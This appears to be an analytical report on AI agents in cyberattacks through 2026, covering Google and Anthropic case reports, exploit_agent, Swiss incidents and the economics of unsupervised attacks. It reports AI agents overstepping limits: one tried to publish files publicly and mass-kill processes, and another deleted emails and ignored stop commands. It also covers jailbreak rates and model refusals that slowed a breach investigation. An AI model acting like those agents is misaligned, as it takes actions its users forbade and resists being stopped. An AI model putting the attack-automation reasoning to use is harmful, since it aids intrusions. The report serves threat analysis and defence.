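Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, mainly describes attackers using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware faster. In April, Google vice-president Sandra Joyce told reporters that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet common (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*).

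The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. Several criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims. Google found it first and worked with the software's maker to disrupt the plan, which may have prevented the attack.

Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. It cited the code's tidy, textbook-like layout, its unusual number of explanatory notes and a severity score that the model had apparently invented. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. To support its view, Google also noted that the flaw was a mistake in the software's logic, which language models are good at spotting and older scanning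 tools tend to miss.

Either way, AI did skilled labour as part of the preparation, while people formed the partnership, planned the campaign and would have decided when to start.

By September, a criminal who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems had set up a group of AI agents there that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials belonging to third parties. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the theft took less than six hours and that the agents solved technical problems without an operator. CyberInsider describes the six hours as the time the attacker needed to build the system and launch the operation, which would mean a person was working for at least part of that time.

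The attacker had also carried out the original break-in and written the agents' instructions. But once the agents were running, they didn't need continuous human input, and nothing in either account suggests that they paused for approval. The evidence for the theft is good because it comes from Mandiant's investigation of a real break-in, but it is harder to know how closely the attacker watched the agents.

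Google's other examples from September were less dramatic. An Iranian group used AI to research targets and translate its messages, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and a Chinese group tried to build an agent for the early stages of an intrusion but never got past development. John Hultquist of Google said that all attackers could now be assumed to use AI "in some capacity", but he was including uses like translation, so we can infer very little from his statement about how many attackers delegate decisions to AI.

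### What people still did with exploit_agent

Google's November report made the strongest claim of AI autonomy. Otto writes that Google's analysts believe exploit_agent carried out the first cyberattack that AI ran without a human in the loop at any stage. The system watched for security patches to popular web software, worked out which flaws they fixed, wrote exploits and launched them automatically at unpatched machines.

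Researchers found the automated system on an exposed server, along with data from victims. The data shows that somebody had used the server in real break-ins, but not how many there were or whether the system was responsible for all of them.

Google's wording, as Otto quotes it, also covers only part of an attack: finding a way in and using it. It refers to attackers who "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". The server also held programs for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and keeping access, including one that removed rival attackers' tools. The news accounts of the report don't establish whether agents or a person ran these programs.

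Before the attack, people certainly built the system, connected it to several AI models, obtained access to those models and switched it on. According to Riley, one comment in its settings is an instruction in Russian to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat". The system therefore needed a person to set it up, and the comment's author may also have expected other people to use it.

It is less clear who chose the victims. The data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. The operator may have chosen these targets deliberately, which would mean a person made the most important decision in advance and left the rest to the system. But the pattern could also reflect which websites happened to run the vulnerable software, in which case the operator gave up that decision too.

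The operator presumably also had plans for the stolen data. Selling it or using it for blackmail would take further decisions, which Google's claim doesn't cover.

By contrast, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the Hugging Face platform during a security exercise in July 2026 with nobody directing them.

Whether exploit_agent was the first depends on the definition of a fully autonomous attack. Google said in September that it had seen none. CyberInsider gives a narrower version of that statement, in which Google hadn't seen attackers use AI to both find and exploit zero-days without human help. Because exploit_agent worked from patches, it used flaws that vendors had already fixed, not zero-days. By CyberInsider's wording, then, the kind of attack Google hadn't seen in September still hadn't been seen in November.

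Anthropic's cases give another reason to doubt that Exploit_agent was "the first". GTG-50020's agents tried to break into live web applications without supervision, and Anthropic disrupted that activity by August. Exploit_agent may have gone further, because it chose by itself which flaws to attack, but "the first" is best understood as the first that Google has found.

Google announced the era of autonomous attacks in the same report, but most of the systems it named there automated only part of an attack. According to Matthews, attackers used one called CAIRN in activity against organisations that included American aerospace companies, and another, based on PentAGI, to look for weaknesses in organisations across Asia. Riley describes these tools as automating separate steps of an intrusion.

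Taken together, the main cases from Anthropic and Google differ as follows.

| Case | Best evidence | What AI did | How well the evidence shows the human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Developer's logs | Most of the intrusion | Well, though only in summary |
| AI-developed zero-day, May 2026 | Style of the code | Wrote the exploit and probably found the flaw | Fairly well for planning, poorly for development |
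| Anthropic's most autonomous groups, December 2025 to August 2026 | Developer's logs | Most or nearly all of some intrusions | Well while operators used Claude |
| Six-hour credential theft, reported in September 2026 | Investigation for the victim | Ran the theft after a person broke in | Well for setting up, poorly for monitoring |
| Exploit_agent, November 2026 | Software and stolen data on a server | Found flaws and launched exploits | Well for the design, poorly for what happened after a break-in |

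### Switzerland's five cases

Government reports are useful because they don't depend on which AI model the attacker used. In late November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the country's first attacks by AI agents. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the five attacks succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and water suppliers, and two of those three succeeded. None of the attacks caused major disruption.

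In its first notice, on 24 November, the agency reported a successful break-in in every case it knew about, but by 26 November its director counted one failure among the five cases. The agency didn't explain the difference. A fifth victim may have come forward, which would be normal in a week-old investigation, but the figures are still provisional.

Failed attacks are probably missing from the count, so four successes out of five also isn't a reliable estimate of the agents' success rate. Some of the victims were small and medium-sized companies that reported voluntarily, and a company is much more likely to investigate and report a break-in than an attempt its defences stopped.

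The Swiss cases provide little evidence about how closely people supervised the AI. The Swiss NCSC describes the kind of system involved as AI agents that find weaknesses and carry out attacks on their own. But its first notice, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, says that the attacks happened "with the assistance of an AI agent", which could also be true if an operator approved every step. Nobody has identified the attackers, so their instructions and any approvals are not available to examine.

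The Swiss NCSC received 27,128 voluntary reports in the first half of 2026, or about 1,000 a week, according to its *Hot topics* (2026). Most of those reports concern things like scams and phishing, so comparing the five cases with that total makes AI attacks look rarer than they are among serious break-ins. Operators of critical infrastructure filed only 200 mandatory reports in the same six months, fewer than eight a week. Three attacks reported within days are more noticeable against that number.

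Italy's computer security response team directly observed cases in which agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours, according to The Hacker News. The team says that such agents run in parallel without human input. This is more persuasive evidence of autonomy than a count of victims, because nobody could carefully approve each step against so many systems at that speed. An operator could still have been watching, ready to stop the agents or decide which captured systems to keep.

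### Less supervision, or better detection

In Anthropic's account of its own cases, human supervision declined steadily. People were still directing the operations it found in June 2025. A few months later, GTG-1002's operators approved only the critical steps, and by mid-2026 some agents were running for days with minimal supervision. Google's reports describe a similar progression, from AI speeding up preparation to AI carrying out exploitation unattended.

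Part of this pattern would appear even if attackers' habits had never changed. If 1% of AI-driven intrusions ran without supervision every year, investigators who examined 50 intrusions would have about a 39% chance of finding at least one such case, and those who examined 300 would have a 95% chance. As companies look harder and agencies learn what to look for, they will keep announcing firsts. They also have reason to publish the most extreme case they find, since a routine one attracts less attention.

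Publicity may add to this, because victims who have just read about AI agents are more likely to suspect one and report it. The Swiss, Italian and British agencies all issued warnings in the week after Google's announcement. The British agency said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, so the warnings probably reflect a real increase too.

Other biases hide unattended attacks. Google suspects that one Chinese-linked group ran open-weight models inside its victims' cloud systems, where no model developer could monitor the group's instructions. Anthropic found criminals using AI accounts stolen from its customers, which made the criminals' activity appear to come from the accounts' owners.

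Even so, better detection can't explain the whole change. Unattended attacks require agents good enough to carry them out, and in mid-2025 the best models were much weaker at long security tasks. In December 2025, Irregular still thought fully autonomous intrusions were out of reach. It is therefore unlikely that cases like those of 2026 were common earlier but went unnoticed.

The least supervised attacks have almost certainly become less supervised, and attackers of several kinds now let agents work for hours without approval. It is still unknown whether the typical attacker supervises less, because none of these reports gives the share of AI-driven intrusions that ran without approval, let alone for two periods counted the same way. Anthropic's 832 accounts come closest to a consistent sample, and most of those attackers were using AI to write tools. Even when agents did nearly all the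 work, people usually still decided whom to rob or spy on and what to do with the proceeds, so these cases are largely consistent with the leverage view on the decisions that matter most to attackers.

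## What attackers gain and lose by removing the human operator

An attacker who could leave a whole attack to an agent might still supervise it. Whether supervision is worth the time depends on which resources the attacker is short of and how damaging a failure would be.

### Why the last few hours of human work matter most

Suppose the operator's time is the only limit on how many attacks a group can carry out. If AI does a share *a* of the work, the group can carry out at most M times as many attacks as it could by hand:

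M = 1 / (1 − a)

Computer scientists use the same formula, Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program can run when only part of it can be sped up. The table applies it to an intrusion that takes 20 hours by hand, like the one at the freight company.

| AI's share of the work | Operator's time per intrusion | Most intrusions possible, compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 hours | 1 times |
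| 85% | 3 hours | 6.7 times |
| 90% | 2 hours | 10 times |
| 95% | 1 hour | 20 times |
| 99% | 12 minutes | 100 times |

An AI system that takes over the first two hours of this job lets the operator run only 11% more intrusions. Once only two hours of the operator's work remain, cutting them to 12 minutes saves slightly less time but lets the operator run ten times as many intrusions. An attacker who has already automated most of the work therefore has a strong reason to automate the rest.

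The share in the formula has to be the share of human work the agent replaces. In the supervised version of the freight company attack, the agent took 99.5% of the actions, and putting that figure into the formula would give a multiple of 200. But the operator still spent two hours on the job, so the true limit was a multiple of ten.

### What runs out before the operator's time

Few attackers would carry out close to 100 times as many attacks, even with AI doing 99% of the work, because another resource, such as a ransomware gang's time for negotiating, would run out first. A gang with 200 operator hours a month could carry out ten 20-hour intrusions by hand, or attempt 1,000 with AI doing 99% of the work. But if its negotiators can handle only 40 victims a month, and every intrusion succeeds, the gang reaches that limit once AI does 75% of the work.

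Running the agents also costs money. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest range had a median cost of $168, and at that price 1,000 attempts a month would cost $168,000. A gang that collects large ransoms could easily afford this, but a criminal who sells stolen passwords for a few dollars each might not be able to.

Making more attempts also means losing tools sooner. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance that defenders will identify a tool and share a way to block it, the chance of losing the tool is about 28% after 67 attempts and 99% after 1,000.

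The supply of software flaws limits attackers less than it used to. According to Otto, Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025.

### When speed makes approval expensive

*Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's researchers put the realistic time for patching internet-facing systems at about 24 hours. Three ten-minute approvals would take only 2% of that time. If the agent waits while its operator sleeps for eight hours, the attacker loses a third of it, but a group that works in shifts can avoid this delay without giving up supervision.

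Minutes might matter more in attacks like those on PaperCut, a print management program. Riley reports that researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure in late August. Four days after disclosure, a campaign hit hundreds of organisations. The security company GreyNoise believes the attackers also used language models to build their exploits. It found that from one foothold they gained administrator control of the victim's network within minutes.

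The attackers had plenty of time to have a person review the exploit before the campaign began. Once they were inside the network, a ten-minute wait for approval could have given an alert defender time to respond. But conventional scripts can also move through a network quickly, so the attack's speed doesn't prove that an AI agent was deciding what to do.

### Doing without skilled operators

DeBolt reports that in October 2025 Intel 471 found little evidence of AI-driven tools in criminal markets and expected their adoption to depend on cheaper model hosting and ready-made kits. A year later, attackers had such a kit in ARTEX, an agent framework made for penetration testing. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that the FBI warned in November 2026 that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government,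 defence, healthcare and other sectors. The users DeBolt mentions include a criminal group based in Cambodia and a campaign linked to China.

A kit like this saves skilled labour whether or not someone watches it. But unskilled operators, like some of the ShinyHunters affiliates, lose less than skilled ones by leaving the agent unsupervised. They are also less likely to notice when it fails.

### Hundreds of exploits that mostly didn't work

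On 21 October 2026, developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and Otto reports that they were probably AI-generated.

Two days after the patches, dozens of experts said none of the attempted attacks had succeeded (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Spencer McIntyre of the security company VulnCheck called many of the exploits "garbage and nonfunctional". The exploits that worked needed test conditions or unusual settings, because a common memory protection stopped them on ordinary servers. Even defenders had trouble telling whether an attack had succeeded. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then withdrew the report.

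John Hultquist of Google was more cautious and said that limited exploitation might already have begun. By 30 October, though, the expected mass hacks had largely not happened, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026).

Skilled people got better results from AI. Whittaker reports that researchers at the security company Calif had used it earlier in the year to develop working exploits from bugs that other researchers had found in 2024 and thought unexploitable. VulnCheck also produced an exploit that overcame the memory protection, which McIntyre said was "far from trivial". The comparison is uncontrolled, and the successful teams may have had more time or better models, but it suggests that expertise still helped people judge whether an exploit would work outside a laboratory.

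An unattended agent can test its own exploits, but the test is useful only if the test machine resembles the real target. If the test machine lacks the usual protections, the agent may conclude that an exploit works and launch it thousands of times. Greig cites a count of more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services still running affected versions on 22 October, so attackers had plenty of targets, but without a working exploit, extra attempts gained them nothing and showed defenders what to look for.

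The failed exploits don't show how often criminals' agents fail. Many circulated on social media, where someone might post a broken exploit for attention. Nobody has established which models wrote them or how closely people supervised the work. Still, an attacker who downloads such code and runs it without checking it would usually fail.

### Noise, accidents and agents that don't stop

Unsupervised agents can also expose an operation, because they tend to be noisy. Markovic reports that Google expects later tools to be stealthier, so this drawback may shrink.

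The risk of accidental damage is harder to estimate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two accidents that an automatic check prevented inside the company. In one, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. In the other, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and delete resources that were training AI models. Neither case involved an attack, but a spy's agent that made the first mistake could publish stolen files and reveal the operation. A ransomware gang's agent that made the second could destroy the data the gang meant to hold for ransom.

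An attack by a government can also cause an unintended political crisis. An AI agent looking for a way into a defence ministry might go through a hospital or a third country's telephone network. The victims would see only the intrusion, and might retaliate as though a commander had ordered it.

Stopping an agent can also be hard. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenClaw, a framework for personal AI agents. A user asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any. The agent lost that instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation, started deleting emails and ignored repeated commands to stop. The user had to shut down the process physically. An attacker whose agent runs on a victim's computer may be unable to do that.

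### How much an approving human catches

Attackers lose something by removing human checks only if those checks were catching mistakes, and people who approve a long series of actions often catch very few. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

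The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for a new default in its product. A spy protecting a year of work would probably pay more attention, but even an operator who caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers would still miss most of them.

People seem to be better at judging larger decisions. Claude Code users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude asked them to approve, although they may just have disagreed with the plans more often. If attackers behave similarly, they could stop approving individual commands and lose little, as long as they still review the choice of target and the general approach.

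Attackers could also have a second AI system check the first for actions likely to expose the operation. Anthropic's check wouldn't suit them, since it blocks destructive actions and actions aimed outside the user's environment, but they could design their own. This would reduce mistakes without taking any of the operator's time, which seriously weakens the argument that attackers need to keep people involved because agents are unreliable.

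### What ordinary users do as they gain experience

Lawful users have been delegating more to coding agents as they get used to them. In early 2026, Anthropic published a study of Claude Code, which then required approval for each action by default. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, *Measuring agent autonomy*.

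Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. This suggests that many of them had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

The study reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. It also warns that some users may have preferred automatic approval from the start and only needed time to change the settings. People who dislike the product may also stop using it, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

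By August, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic then made automatic checking the default for most individual users, so later figures will partly reflect that decision.

Attackers might delegate faster than these users, because they don't answer to an employer for damage to someone else's computers and many want to run attacks while they sleep. But they also have reasons to delegate more slowly. An intruder may never learn which action alerted the defenders, while a programmer can usually see a mistake and undo it. Providers also close attackers' accounts, which can stop them from using one tool long enough to trust it as ordinary users do. The study is therefore better evidence that people tend to supervise less when things go well than of how quickly criminals will do so.

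### When an unsupervised attack pays

A simple calculation combines the time saved with the cost of failure. Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds, V the value of success, L the loss from a failure (such as a ruined tool or an arrest) and h the operator's hours. The expected return per operator hour is:

(pV − (1 − p)L) / h

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a successful attack is worth $100,000 to both an opportunistic criminal and a spy. A failed attack costs the criminal $1,000 and the spy the equivalent of $50,000. With human supervision, an attack takes two hours and succeeds half the time. Without it, an attack takes 12 minutes and succeeds 10% of the time with today's agent or 40% with a better one.

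| Attacker | Supervised, per hour | Unsupervised at 10% success, per hour | Unsupervised at 40% success, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic criminal | $24,750 | $45,500 | $197,000 |
| Spy | $12,500 | −$175,000 | $50,000 |

The criminal already earns more per hour without supervision, while the spy would lose heavily by giving it up. With the better agent, the spy also earns more per hour without supervision. But a spy with only one worthwhile target should compare returns per attack, which are $25,000 with supervision and $10,000 without. As agents improve, an attacker with many targets can therefore have reason to stop supervising long before an attacker with a single target does.

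### Which attackers would let go first

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and the time they can devote to an attack. This is more precise than calling someone a criminal or a spy, since two criminal groups can differ greatly. To predict how much human supervision an attacker will keep, forecasters also need to know what the attacker would lose by failing. The table gives the likely pattern for four broad types of attacker.

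| Attacker | Main gain from removing the operator | Main loss | Decisions people are most likely to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic criminals | Many more attempts | Wasted attempts and money | The type of victim and how to sell what the agent steals |
| Ransomware groups | More victims and faster break-ins | Ruined data, unwanted police attention | When to encrypt files, and the ransom |
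| Espionage services | Continuous searching and collection | Exposure of valuable access and tools | Targets and risky moves inside a network |
| Military units | Speed during a conflict | Civilian harm, escalation, effects at the wrong time | Targets, timing and permitted effects |

Opportunistic criminals have the strongest reason to operate without human supervision, as exploit_agent's automatic attacks on unpatched machines suggest. Ransomware groups have a similar reason during the break-in, but a mistake becomes more expensive once they have a victim who might pay.

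The need for secrecy doesn't stop spies from trying noisy tools. Markovic reports that suspected Chinese espionage groups have been experimenting with agent frameworks, and that Google found one China-linked group building its own, probably for spying. These groups may still supervise their agents closely, and they may use noisy ones only where they have little to lose.

### Law and command approval in military operations

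Armed forces have lawyers and commanders who review operations. A legal review of a new weapon considers whether its users can aim it at military targets and limit its effects. Before an attack in wartime, the commander must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Most of this review happens before launch, so it doesn't require anyone to approve each command an agent runs.

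If the agent chooses its own route, a commander may approve an attack on an air-defence network without knowing that the agent will later go through a company that also serves hospitals. The armed forces could set strict limits in advance or require the agent to get approval before it enters another network. Either would keep the most important decisions under human control while leaving the technical work to the agent.

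The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't govern autonomous cyberattack systems. Its 2023 version expressly excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", and the original directive made a similar exclusion (Department of Defense, 2012). Another update was pending by July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

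The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop, even for the weapons it covers. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explains that developers of autonomous weapons had to pass a demanding senior review unless they qualified for an exemption. The directive excludes cyber weapons, so they don't need that review, but commanders must still follow the laws of war and their orders when using them.

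Existing law may give civilian hackers in a war a reason to remove the human operator. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, an act counts as direct participation only if it causes the harm in one step or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. Saito and colleagues argue that a hacker who approves each of an agent's steps meets this test, but one who only sets a broad goal and leaves may not. The law might then treat the second hacker more like someone who makes weapons.

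Saito and colleagues distinguish launching an agent from planting a mine, which counts as taking a direct part in hostilities even if the mine explodes weeks later. They argue that the person who plants a mine has already fixed the decisions that lead to harm, whereas an agent makes many of them after the hacker has gone. They propose asking how specific the hacker's instructions were at launch. This is an argument about how to apply the guidance, and a state under attack might well reject it. Few hackers are likely to choose their level of supervision on this basis, and ordinary laws against hacking would still apply to them.

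Public statements show military interest in AI agents but reveal little about supervision. In September 2026, officials previewed a Pentagon cyber strategy that emphasised offensive operations and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*). A month later, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reported that a US Army task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. Such teams defend the military's own networks, where they have permission to work and can more easily repair mistakes. The plan is therefore weak evidence that the army would let agents attack an enemy without supervision.

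## Who can use these systems, and whether defenders keep up

An attacker who wants an AI agent to carry out an intrusion unattended needs a good enough model and a target that is still vulnerable. The most capable models are closed, meaning their developers run them and decide who can use them. Open-weight models, which nobody can monitor or withdraw once they are released, catch up within months. In the meantime, defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. So far, defenders have found flaws much faster than they have fixed them.

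### How far behind open-weight models are

Testers measure the lag by finding a closed model that performed about as well as a given open-weight model and counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results for July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow security tasks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. When AISI ran similar tests on open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

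The lag was longer on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, so on average it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 had not been among the best closed models at security tasks, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best closed models on long attacks.

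AISI couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found the model strongest on short, self-contained tasks. Compounding errors could produce this pattern even without a specific weakness at planning. A model that is 99% reliable at each step finishes 32 steps almost twice as often as one that is 97% reliable, though the two would score almost the same on single tasks. AISI considers its result for long attacks weaker evidence than its result for narrow tasks, because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

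Lyptus Research, whose time horizons for security tasks appear earlier, put an older model, GLM-5, 5.7 months behind the best closed models. That happens to equal the doubling time Lyptus found for models since 2024, so the best open-weight model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one could. For a lag of L months and a doubling time of d months, the best closed model's horizon is longer by a factor of:

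2^(L / d)

Open-weight models can therefore be further behind in ability even when their lag in months is shorter. If horizons double every eight months, an eight-month lag means that closed models have horizons twice as long. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of only 5.5 months means that closed models have horizons 2.25 times as long.

AISI also warned that its July estimate couldn't be used to predict how soon an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had improved on earlier models by an unusually large amount. The first attempt, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, fell well short. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5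 for the most capable American models. In a test of writing exploits, the best models gained full control of the target software in about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported the first complete attack by any model. By that measure, the lag was short, but an operator who wants to leave a model unsupervised on a valuable target has to wait until it succeeds reliably.

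By December, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on the three newer ranges that AISI built. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed one of them in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. This shows that the two are roughly comparable, but ten attempts each are too few to show that Kimi is better.

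| Source | Open-weight model | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Security tests | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus | GLM-5 | Security tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Long attacks, stronger protection | 4 months to release, 5 to open weights |

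GLM-5.3, from August, was six to seven months behind on an index of security ability made by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI, Lyptus and Epoch used different tests and models, so their agreement on roughly four to seven months is good evidence for the recent past. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune its set-up for them.

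The cost of running these models is unlikely to stop many attackers. At advertised prices, a long run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run, but repeated attempts help only with attacks that V4-Pro can sometimes complete. Each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

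None of these figures measures when attackers start using a model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes three periods: the lag between release dates, the time an attacker needs to find an adequate substitute "through any channel", and the time until a real attack. A criminal group may take months to adopt a new open-weight model, or may already have access to a closed one.

### How developers limit access

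The strictest way to limit access is to give a model only to chosen organisations. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, which could use the model to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations it didn't name, and in June it added about 150 more. Anthropic doesn't serve companies controlled from China or Russia.

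The restriction kept a considerably better tool from everyone else. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on an exploit-writing test, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. The public versions of those two models also restricted risky security work.

Developers can also limit their strongest security features to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. For other users, the developers train models to refuse harmful requests, run automatic filters that block suspicious activity, and ban accounts that break the rules.

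Most of these measures stop working once anyone can download a model, and AISI points out that people with a copy can often easily undo its training to refuse. Z.ai did delay publishing GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while selected security partners tested it (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026), but this gave defenders at most that long to prepare.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, much as Mythos Preview could. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in showing that closed models are safer. But others have also found that open-weight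 models will help. AISI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, even without modification.

By this account, Glasswing gave defenders a head start of a little under five months, from early April until Z.ai published GLM-5.3 at the end of August. Lawfare, a law and security publication, argues that governments can no longer keep powerful offensive AI out of malicious hands. The release of GLM-5.3 supports this for abilities that open-weight models already have, but access limits still delay attackers' use of newer abilities.

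Limits can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a breach, commercial models refused to analyse material from the attack, so the company used its own copy of GLM-5.2 instead. This is evidence that the problem exists, but nobody has published figures on how often such refusals slow an investigation.

Some attackers get around the limits by buying illicit access to closed models from resellers. The NCSC reported in November 2026 that attackers were using such access as well as cheap open-weight models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). For these attackers, the open-weight lag overstates the wait for a capable model. But resold access still goes through the developer's computers, so the developer can cut it off, which makes it less suitable for an unattended attack than an equally capable open-weight model.

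### Why defenders find flaws faster than they fix them

Mosk estimated Glasswing's effect by comparing the participating companies with Chinese technology firms, which could not take part. Relative to those firms, the participants more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per company per month. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

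Companies outside the programme may have benefited too. Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, had no access to Mythos Preview and now had to compete with it. After the launch, those who had worked only on participants' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

The number of flaws that attackers exploited didn't change relative to large non-Chinese firms. This suggests that publishing so many flaws didn't help attackers, but the programme hadn't visibly reduced attacks either. The share exploited fell, but that happens whenever the total rises and the number exploited stays the same. The comparison with Chinese firms is imperfect because Anthropic chose the participants and China has different disclosure rules.

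Other figures make fixes look much slower. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found. In November 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4%.

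The 4% probably understates maintainers' eventual success, since they may have received many of the reports recently and a ledger can miss fixes. Mosk's result may err in the other direction. Finders usually keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready or a deadline passes, so the public records Mosk used leave out many unfixed flaws. The participants are also mostly large companies with paid security staff, while volunteers maintain much open-source software.

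Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). A small project couldn't hire enough people to do the same.

Finding flaws is easier to speed up than fixing them. A company can run many copies of a model over its code at once. But for each flaw, a maintainer has to confirm that it is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, test it and publish it. Someone also has to check the reports that turn out to be false. Users aren't safe until they install the fix, and some fixes don't fully work. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, cites an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

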